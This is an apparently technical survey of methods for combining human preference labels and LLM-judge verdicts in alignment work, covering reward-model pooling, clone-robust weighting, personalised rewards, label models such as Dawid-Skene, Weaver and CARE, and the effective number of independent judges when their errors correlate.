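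Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction can be lost this way. They compare the best achievable average with what a method achieves in the worst case. The ratio depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, a person picks the better of two responses at opposite ends of the satisfaction scale 99.3% of the time. At that β, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model can make it much worse. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible guarantee. Instead of learning scores, it trains a policy to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any other policy. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

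Response times might supply some of the missing information. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), choices and response times together are enough to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters. The result assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is doubtful, but recording the times takes almost no extra effort.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who rank A, B, C claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 0.725 to 0.45 and A wins. A would still win if only about two-thirds of them lied. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people rating a public chatbot on a political question might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a learning method, Median-of-MLEs, that approximately removes the incentive.

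### Why near-duplicate responses matter

A response's average win rate depends on the responses it is compared with, and in RLHF an LLM usually writes those. Halpern and colleagues point out that an LLM's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings affects the fitted reward model, even though it is weak evidence of what people want.

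Suppose the dataset has ten wordings of A, nine of B and one of C, and that raters are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. The average win rate is 0.526 for each wording of A and 0.500 for each wording of B, so A ranks first. Adding two more wordings of C raises these averages to 0.529 and 0.548, so B ranks first even though the raters' preferences are the same. B gains more because it beats C every time, while A beats C only 55% of the time.

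Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prevent this by giving near-duplicates less weight:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \text{ preferred to } y)\,\log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

They also add a small penalty on large scores. The weight w(x) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response in the dataset. Distances are measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. For example, if the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, the middle response gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. If a fourth response is added right next to one of the outer two, that pair gets a combined weight of 0.42, while the other outer response falls only to 0.34 and the middle one to 0.24. A reworded version of a response therefore mostly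 shares the original's weight.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate raters who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard fit's top-scoring topic from romance to art, but hardly changed the weighted fit. They designed the test to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

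Survey data suggest that it isn't rare for a Borda ranking to depend on how often each answer is used as an opponent. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer to 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each answer served as an opponent could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions, and the top answer for 9%.

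The weighted fit makes the ranking stable and needs no extra human labels, but it doesn't settle who should win. In the example, A comes first if C's region has less than a tenth of the total weight, and B does if it has more. That region's weight depends on the embedding and on which responses the developer counts as possible.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

The main alternatives differ in the labels they need:

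| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One pooled score | Anonymous labels, one per comparison |
| Majority vote before fitting | Several raters per comparison |
| Predicted distribution of rewards | Anonymous labels, one per comparison |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | Several labels per rater, with rater identities or known groups |
| Average of the groups' rewards | At least two labels linked to the same rater, and preferably labels from every group |
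| Personal rewards | Many identified raters for the shared part, then roughly 3 to 50 labels per new person |

Predicting a distribution is the cheapest change. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each response a mean μ and a spread σ in place of one score:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(\text{chosen}) - \mu(\text{rejected})}{\sqrt{\sigma(\text{chosen})^2 + \sigma(\text{rejected})^2}}\right)$$

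Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability much as the sigmoid does. A wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%. The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The training data did not include which criterion had been used for each comparison. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A version that predicted a distribution, and ranked responses by its 1st percentile, did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

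The predicted spread is probably more useful for flagging disagreement than for measuring it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can reliably recover the variance between raters from anonymous labels, so the spread depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Ranking by a low percentile also penalises any response that divides people, which makes bland answers even more likely to be chosen.

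A developer who wants to protect minorities can instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) group raters automatically. They assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best fits that rater's labels, retrain each model on its raters' labels, and repeat. They then train the policy using the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

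In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters. A single reward model trained on the pooled feedback of two equally large groups predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%, worse than chance. In a test on 50 prompts, the minority preferred the worst-off method's responses to the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a policy trained on the pooled reward. The majority's preference rate was also slightly higher with the worst-off method, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%.

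It is hard to tell which group is worst off because each group's scores have an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 5 from all of one group's scores would make that group nearly always the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. Scoring every group against the same reference response would give them a common zero, but someone has to choose the reference. A small group with extreme demands could also dominate the training.

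Shirali and colleagues prefer the average of the groups' rewards. Two labels linked to the same person allow an approximate correction to the pooled fit. If every group labels every comparison, a method can recover the right average, but their simplest version discards every comparison on which the groups disagree. They prove that with more than three groups, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly must also discard these comparisons. In a test with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, discarding them raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest that training a reward model for each group and averaging the scores may be more practical, because it uses all the labels.

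### Personal reward models

Training a separate reward model for every person would take far too many labels. LoRe, a method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, learns a few reward functions that everyone shares and a short list of weights for each person:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and u is the user. Once the shared functions exist, a new user needs to supply only enough labels to set K weights. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same form in *PerSPL* and add unlabelled responses. The model predicts which of these each user would like and trains on its confident predictions. The paper compares several methods on real people's choices. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, known users supplied 25 labels each and new users supplied 12. For Reddit summaries,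 known users supplied 100 each and new users 50.

| Accuracy, known / new users | Chatbot Arena | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model, no labels from these users | 80.3% / 76.9% | 64.5% / 64.6% |
| One model on pooled labels | 80.3% / 78.1% | 63.2% / 64.3% |
| LoRe | 81.3% / 78.4% | 65.3% / 68.4% |
| PerSPL | 83.0% / 81.0% | 70.7% / 70.1% |

The Chatbot Arena test had only 38 users, and the gains were at most about three points, similar to the spread between runs. The gain on summaries was larger, but personalisation may not explain all of it. Without the unlabelled responses, PerSPL still reached 69.5% for known users, four points more than LoRe with the same kind of model, so details of the training must also matter. On two benchmarks with simulated users, PerSPL beat the pooled model by seven to nine points, so simulations may overstate how much real people would gain.

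A reward model may need only a few labels from each new user. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of labels per simulated new user from 10 to 50, accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses a language model to infer a user's preferences from examples, reports 59.8% accuracy with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Most of the labels are therefore needed for the shared part, and they must come from many people, with a record of who gave each one.

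Personal rewards work best when each user gets a different response. They are less suitable for questions of fact or safety, where a developer may not want the answer to depend on the user's taste. A single policy for everyone still requires combining the personal scores. Averaging them gives people who label consistently more weight than people who care just as much but label carelessly, because consistent labels lead to scores that are further apart.

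## Working out how far to trust each evaluator

When several evaluators judge the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct, a developer can often beat a plain average by giving more weight to the accurate ones. If evaluator j is right with probability p, and the evaluators make their mistakes independently, the best weight for its vote is

$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

An evaluator that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that guesses at random gets zero. A single 90% evaluator therefore outvotes two 70% evaluators. To use the formula, the developer has to know each evaluator's accuracy. The developer can measure it against human labels or try to infer it from how often the evaluators agree with one another.

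### Weights learned from labels

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, compared several ways of using labels. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, write 100 responses to each question in maths, science and general-knowledge datasets. They then used 33 open reward models and LLM judges to choose one response per question, and counted how often the chosen response was correct.

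The simplest method is to find the best evaluator and ignore the rest. A public leaderboard was a poor guide to the best one on the maths set MATH500, where the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench chose a correct response for 78.2% of questions, compared with 78.0% for always taking the first response. The best reward model for these questions reached 94.4%, but a developer would need the answers to identify it. With only 100 labelled comparisons, the measured accuracy of an evaluator that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a developer can easily pick the wrong one from a large panel.

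Ignoring the other evaluators also wastes information. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best reward model reached 58.4% and the five best together reached 64.1%.

Naive Bayes uses the whole panel. The developer counts, on labelled responses, how often each evaluator approves a correct response and how often it approves a wrong one. Bayes' rule then combines the votes on a new response:

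$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{votes}) \propto P(\text{correct}) \prod_j P(\text{vote}_j \mid \text{correct})$$

The product assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, so two nearly identical evaluators count twice. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting all the weights together:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_j w_j s_j\Big)$$

Here s is an evaluator's score and b is a constant. Two near-duplicate evaluators share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Logistic regression can also use the raw scores, which gave 3 to 6 points more than reducing them to yes-or-no votes.

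Panels with weights fitted to every label beat panels with equal weights by 7.8 points on average and by up to 11.2. These gains are upper limits, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted the weights to the same answers they used for scoring. When they fitted the weights to 1% of the labels, the success rate fell by about 20 points. A developer with so few labels would probably do better with equal weights.

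A small neural network can learn more flexible rules, for instance that a low truthfulness score matters more than a high one. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave ten LLM judges a rubric each, for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, and had them score 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback. They measured R², the share of the variation in preference scores that each method predicted:

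| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of one smooth curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.578 |

Part of the gain over the mean may come only from rescaling the scores. The linear regressions took the mean or the best judge's score as input, and rescaling a mean doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher.

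The larger problem is that the preference scores came from an LLM playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The judges were LLMs too, so they and the simulated raters may share tastes and blind spots that people don't have. R² also varied widely by persona, from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. The experiment shows that a learned rule can reproduce an LLM's scores better than a mean can, but not how well it would predict human preferences or how many human labels it would need.

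Its sum of curves, which shows what each judge contributes, made very little use of the harmlessness judge. This result is worth testing with real people. If few of the responses were harmful, relying so little on that judge would improve the average fit but still make a bad reward, because training would later steer the model toward the harmful responses that the judge is meant to catch.

### Dawid-Skene: accuracy from agreement

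In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracies without knowing any of the right answers. It was the first widely used label model, a statistical model that infers the hidden true labels and each evaluator's accuracy together. The idea is that an evaluator who usually agrees with the others is probably good, and that agreement with good evaluators should count for more. For comparisons between responses A and B, the procedure is:

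1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. For each evaluator, count how often it votes A when A is better and how often it votes B when B is better. These rates make up its confusion matrix.
3. Use the rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that A is better in each comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting a comparison with a 70% probability as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, until the numbers settle.

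Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. The version in *Can We Trust This Evaluation* (2026) stops after 200 rounds, or earlier if no probability changes by more than one ten-millionth.

Suppose three evaluators are really right 80%, 70% and 90% of the time, with independent errors, and A is better in half of a very large set of comparisons. The estimates then develop as follows:

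| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority vote | 85% | 77% | 89% |
| After the second round | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Final estimate | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Comparing evaluators with the majority vote overstates the accuracy of the two weaker ones because their own votes help decide the majority. The first recalculation starts to correct this. When evaluators 1 and 2 outvote evaluator 3, the majority is estimated to have only a 70% chance of being right, so evaluator 3's estimated accuracy falls less for disagreeing.

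Dawid-Skene needs a lot of data when evaluators give marks instead of votes. On a five-point scale, each evaluator's confusion matrix has 25 entries, and a few hundred responses leave only a handful of observations for many of them. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the number of parameters by using the fact that the marks are ordered:

$$P(\text{mark} \ge k) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha_j\,\theta - \beta_{j,k})$$

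Here θ is the response's hidden quality, α measures how closely evaluator j's marks follow it, and the thresholds β show how harsh or lenient the evaluator is. On a five-point scale, each evaluator has five parameters, one α and four thresholds. An evaluator's influence grows roughly with the square of α, so one that marks at random has almost no influence.

Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many responses as AGORA to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. AGORA's loss from estimating its parameters shrinks in proportion to the number of responses, whereas a plain mean has a fixed loss from ignoring the differences between evaluators. The proof therefore also shows that equal weights are good enough when the evaluators are about equally good, unless there are many responses. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with human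 ratings than those of the other score-combining methods Ahn tested.

Label models assume that every comparison has one true answer. This is reasonable for a maths problem but not for a matter of taste. If seven raters always prefer the shorter response and three always prefer the longer one, Dawid-Skene estimates that the seven are always right and the three always wrong. It then counts each vote from the three as evidence for the opposite side, whereas a plain vote count would have recorded the 70–30 split.

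### The three-evaluator identity

When three evaluators each vote for either A or B, a short formula gives their accuracies directly. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Suppose that A is better half the time. For each evaluator, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses at random. E₁₂ is the product of evaluator 1's and evaluator 2's votes, averaged over all comparisons. It is +1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do.

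If the errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, then E₁₂ = a₁a₂, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Two evaluators would give one equation with two unknowns. Three evaluators give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

with matching formulas for the other two. Suppose the average products are E₁₂ = 0.24, E₁₃ = 0.48 and E₂₃ = 0.32. Then a₁ is 0.6, a₂ is 0.4 and a₃ is 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of 80%, 70% and 90%. These are the same three evaluators as before, and again no one has supplied a single label.

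The square root could also be negative. Three evaluators that are right 20%, 30% and 10% of the time would produce the same products, so the developer has to assume that most of the panel is better than chance.

The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 are both swayed by polished formatting. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they are now wrong together on 12.5% of comparisons instead of 6%, which raises E₁₂ to 0.5. The other two products stay the same, and the formula gives:

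| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Estimate with independent errors | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors | 93% | 79% | 78% |

Evaluator 3, the best of the three, now ranks last because the formula counts the extra agreement between the other two as skill. This error also affects the reward, because weights based on these estimates let evaluator 1 outvote the other two combined. The panel is then right only 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a plain majority vote and 90% for evaluator 3 alone.

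The three products can't reveal the problem, because three unknowns can fit three numbers exactly. Adding a fourth evaluator helps, because it gives six products for four unknowns, and different trios may then give contradictory estimates for the same evaluator. But if the whole panel shares a bias, all the trios can give the same wrong estimate. A few labels test the estimates more directly. On 100 labelled comparisons, evaluator 3 would be right about 90 times, give or take 3, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 78%.

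### Weaver

Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built, applies this approach to 33 evaluators, which they call verifiers. It first rescales each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into votes of "correct" or "incorrect". It then drops evaluators that give nearly everything the same verdict, unless the share of correct responses makes that plausible. In one test, dropping these evaluators raised the average success rate from 79.4% to 85.2%.

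Next, Weaver estimates the accuracies from a more general form of the identity, which doesn't require half the responses to be correct. It also allows an evaluator to be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. For every pair of evaluators i and j, with votes S and a true label y,

$$P(S_i, S_j) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(S_i \mid y)\,P(S_j \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Weaver counts votes to get the left side and uses a few labelled questions to estimate P(y), the share of responses that are correct. It then searches for the accuracies that best fit all the pairs at once, combines the votes by naive Bayes, and picks the response most likely to be correct.

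| Method | Average success rate on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer among 100 responses | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among 100 responses | 91.9% |

Weaver also slightly beat OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, which averaged 86.7% with a single response. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and the evaluators were no larger, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. Perfect selection would have reached 97.4%, so the small evaluators still missed many correct responses.

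The gap of almost 19 points between Weaver and the plain average overstates what the weights contribute. That average used the ten reward models that ranked highest on a general leaderboard, and some of them were evidently poor at these questions. Another plain average in the same paper scored 92.4%, 66.2%, 95.1% and 87.4% on the four benchmarks, a mean of about 85%, compared with about 88% for Weaver. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the right evaluators. Weights helped most on GPQA Diamond, where Weaver led by 7 points. On MATH500, Weaver scored 93.4%, a point below the best single reward model.

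Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe Weaver as needing very little labelled data, which is true of the weights, but several other steps in the process also use labels.

The first is the development set, which contains 1% of the questions, or about 5 to 10 per benchmark. Weaver uses it to estimate the share of correct responses and to set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. It is unclear how large this set needs to be. In one test, Weaver reached 84.5% with 1% of the questions and 87.5% with 5%, but in another it reached 87.5% with only 1%. Each question has 100 responses, which can all be labelled automatically on these benchmarks because the correct answer is known. If people had to judge open-ended responses, 5 to 10 questions would require 500 to 1,000 judgements.

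The researchers also used labels to help choose the panel, excluding reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. This screening supports the assumption that most evaluators beat chance, but it requires knowing the correct answers to those questions.

Grouping the questions by difficulty could require far more labels. In some tests, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a separate Weaver model to each difficulty group. They measured difficulty by the share of a question's 100 responses that were correct, which requires the true answer to every test question. For the 70-billion-parameter model, grouping lowered the average score from 85.8% with one group to 84.0% with two, but it raised the score on one benchmark, MMLU Pro, from 88.4% to 90.2%. The headline result for MMLU Pro is also 90.2%, but another table reports the same score without grouping, so it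 isn't certain that the headline result depends on the true answers. For the smaller model, grouping and tuned thresholds together added 4.8 points.

Finally, Weaver's panel included many public reward models that had already been trained on preference data, among them Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which is biased toward polished responses. Weaver needs fewer labels to weight its evaluators because it relies on the labels other people collected to train them. The compact 400-million-parameter model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained on Weaver's output also relies on those training labels, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

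### Allowing for shared errors

If evaluators share errors, a label model can try to model the cause. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that scores depend on the response's true quality and on other hidden factors, such as its length or style, that affect several evaluators' scores at once.

Their simpler version, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how closely each pair of judges is linked once the others are taken into account. It splits this matrix into two parts:

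$$\Theta = S - L$$

S has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L captures a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it.

The second version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups, with no strong direct links between judges in different groups. It analyses the products of scores across all three groups, much as the three-evaluator identity uses products across pairs. From these it estimates how each judge scores good and bad responses, with and without the hidden bias.

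Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small LLM judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets with two-way labels, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
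| PKU, safer response | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On the two PKU datasets, Dawid-Skene fell about 17 points below the plain average. Shared errors are a likely cause, as in the worked example, although the test doesn't isolate them. CARE-Tensor beat the average on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did so on only three. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six further datasets, which used numerical scores. Its largest advertised improvement, 26.8% on UltraFeedback, is over a majority vote. The improvement over a plain average is about 9%.

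The method can't tell from the scores alone which hidden factor is quality, so it assumes quality is the strongest one. This worked well on the scoring datasets, where the strongest factor gave the lowest error whenever CARE-SVD found several. But if a panel of similar judges responds more to length than to quality, the method would mistake length for quality and reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor when the assumption is in doubt.

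One of their own checks gives some reason for doubt. They added two human annotators and two crude programs, one of them sensitive to length, to a panel of ten LLM judges. CARE-SVD correctly assigned the length program to a separate factor, but the two people had loadings of only 0.34 on the supposed quality factor, while Mistral-7B had 0.80. The human ratings may simply be noisier, or the factor may partly reflect what LLMs tend to rate highly.

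CARE also uses labels for tuning. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and chose the settings that performed best on that portion, from 11 options for CARE-SVD and 25 combinations for CARE-Tensor. That portion may contain far more labels than Weaver's development set, and the published results don't show how CARE performs without labels for tuning.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the links between judges directly, using a model from physics in which two judges can tend to agree for reasons other than the true answer. But a panel of 33 judges has 528 pairs, and estimating a separate link for each would take a lot of data.

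### Skill that depends on the question

All these methods except Weaver's difficulty groups give an evaluator the same reliability on every question of a given kind. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, let it vary. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the question and response and estimates the probability s that the true answer is yes. Each judge has two skill numbers: p₁, its chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and p₀, its chance of saying no when the answer is no. Together they predict the judge's verdict:

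$$P(\text{judge says yes}) = p_1\,s + (1 - p_0)(1 - s)$$

Training adjusts GPT-2 and the skill numbers until they predict the judges' verdicts well. In the most flexible version, SkillAggregation-X, the skill numbers also depend on the question. A penalty on (p₀ + p₁ − 1)² stops overconfident judges from gaining too much influence. For a judge that is equally good at both answers, p₀ + p₁ − 1 equals a in the three-evaluator identity. Bayes' rule then combines GPT-2's estimate with the judges' votes.

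Sun and colleagues tested panels of up to ten judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and panels of five larger ones:

| Accuracy, smaller / larger judges | HaluEval (invented facts) | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% / 80.8% | 67.5% / 83.6% | 63.9% / 70.6% |
| Dawid-Skene | 76.8% / 80.9% | 67.8% / 84.1% | 64.7% / 70.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on the majority vote | 78.8% / 83.0% | 67.3% / 82.4% | 63.8% / 70.5% |
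| SkillAggregation-X | 81.1% / 84.8% | 68.8% / 84.6% | 64.4% / 70.7% |

The gain is substantial only on HaluEval, and about half of it appears when GPT-2 is trained only to imitate the majority vote. On that dataset, GPT-2 seems to learn something useful from the text itself and so act as an extra evaluator. On human preferences in Chatbot Arena, the smaller judges did slightly better with Dawid-Skene, and the choice of method hardly mattered for the larger judges.

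SkillAggregation assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer and the question are fixed. This is weaker than the usual assumption, since it allows all the judges to do badly on a hard type of question. The assumption still fails if the same trick in a response misleads them, and Sun and colleagues report that their judges sometimes made correlated errors. Training uses no labels, but the researchers used 250 labelled examples to choose settings and a small labelled sample to remove judges that performed at about chance level.

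Some of the smaller judges shared an error: they tended to choose whichever Chatbot Arena response came first. Sun and colleagues removed it directly by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. This doubled the computation but needed no labels. It raised the majority vote from 63.9% to 66.3%, a much larger gain than any weighting method had achieved on that dataset. With the corrected judgements, a plain average reached 66.8% and SkillAggregation-X 66.9%.

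## How many independent judgements a panel contains

Every way of combining evaluators depends on how independent their mistakes are. A panel's effective number of judgements is the number of independent evaluators that would be as informative as the panel. For nine equally good judges, this number is nine if their errors are unrelated and one if they always err on the same responses. Real panels fall somewhere in between.

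### The formula and its ceiling

Score each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every judge's errors have the same variance σ², and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the average of k judges' errors contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

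For n independent judges the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for surveys that interview several people from one neighbourhood. As the number of evaluators k grows, the effective number of independent judgements approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between evaluators.

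A modest-looking correlation does a lot of damage. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% when their errors are independent and on 17% when the correlation is 0.391. At that correlation, the formula gives:

| Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 18 | 2.35 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

Doubling a panel of nine judges adds less than a fifth of an independent judgement, whereas halving the correlation between the judges would raise the effective number from 2.2 to about 3.5. The ceiling on the effective number assumes that new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones, so adding a less correlated evaluator could raise the number above it.

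The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate the panel is. A team can't calculate it from agreement alone, because good judges agree when they are right. The team also needs items with trusted answers (checking labels).

### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a test of nine LLM judges from seven model families. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. In RewardBench, the judge chooses between two responses to a prompt.

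To find out how much harm shared errors do, Kohli measured how often each judge mistakes one label for another, separately for items on which people disagree a little, somewhat or a lot. Kohli then simulated the judges' votes, drawing each one independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
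| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent vote | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap to independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it elsewhere. Some judges made the panel less accurate. For example, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was correct 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong, so unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be from an independent panel. Still, accuracy was only 63.1% on the other 681 items, so disagreement is a useful sign of which items humans should label.

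MNLI probably exaggerates the problem, because many of its items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so a judge is often marked wrong for an answer that many annotators also gave. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on those 179 clearer items, and RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest figure.

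Kohli estimates that ten people would have an effective number of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulates these people by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, so their votes are independent once the item is fixed. The effective numbers are below ten only because some items divide people more than others. A realistic target for a panel of LLMs on MNLI is therefore nearer six than nine, and 2.2 is still far below that.

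Changing the instructions didn't help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Different companies, same mistakes

Using models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors on MNLI in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judgements to 1.93. Family mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where the difference in correlation was 0.11.

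A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above these random rates is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But two models with no publicly stated link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

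Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. The effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel's members individually better but also more alike. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake.

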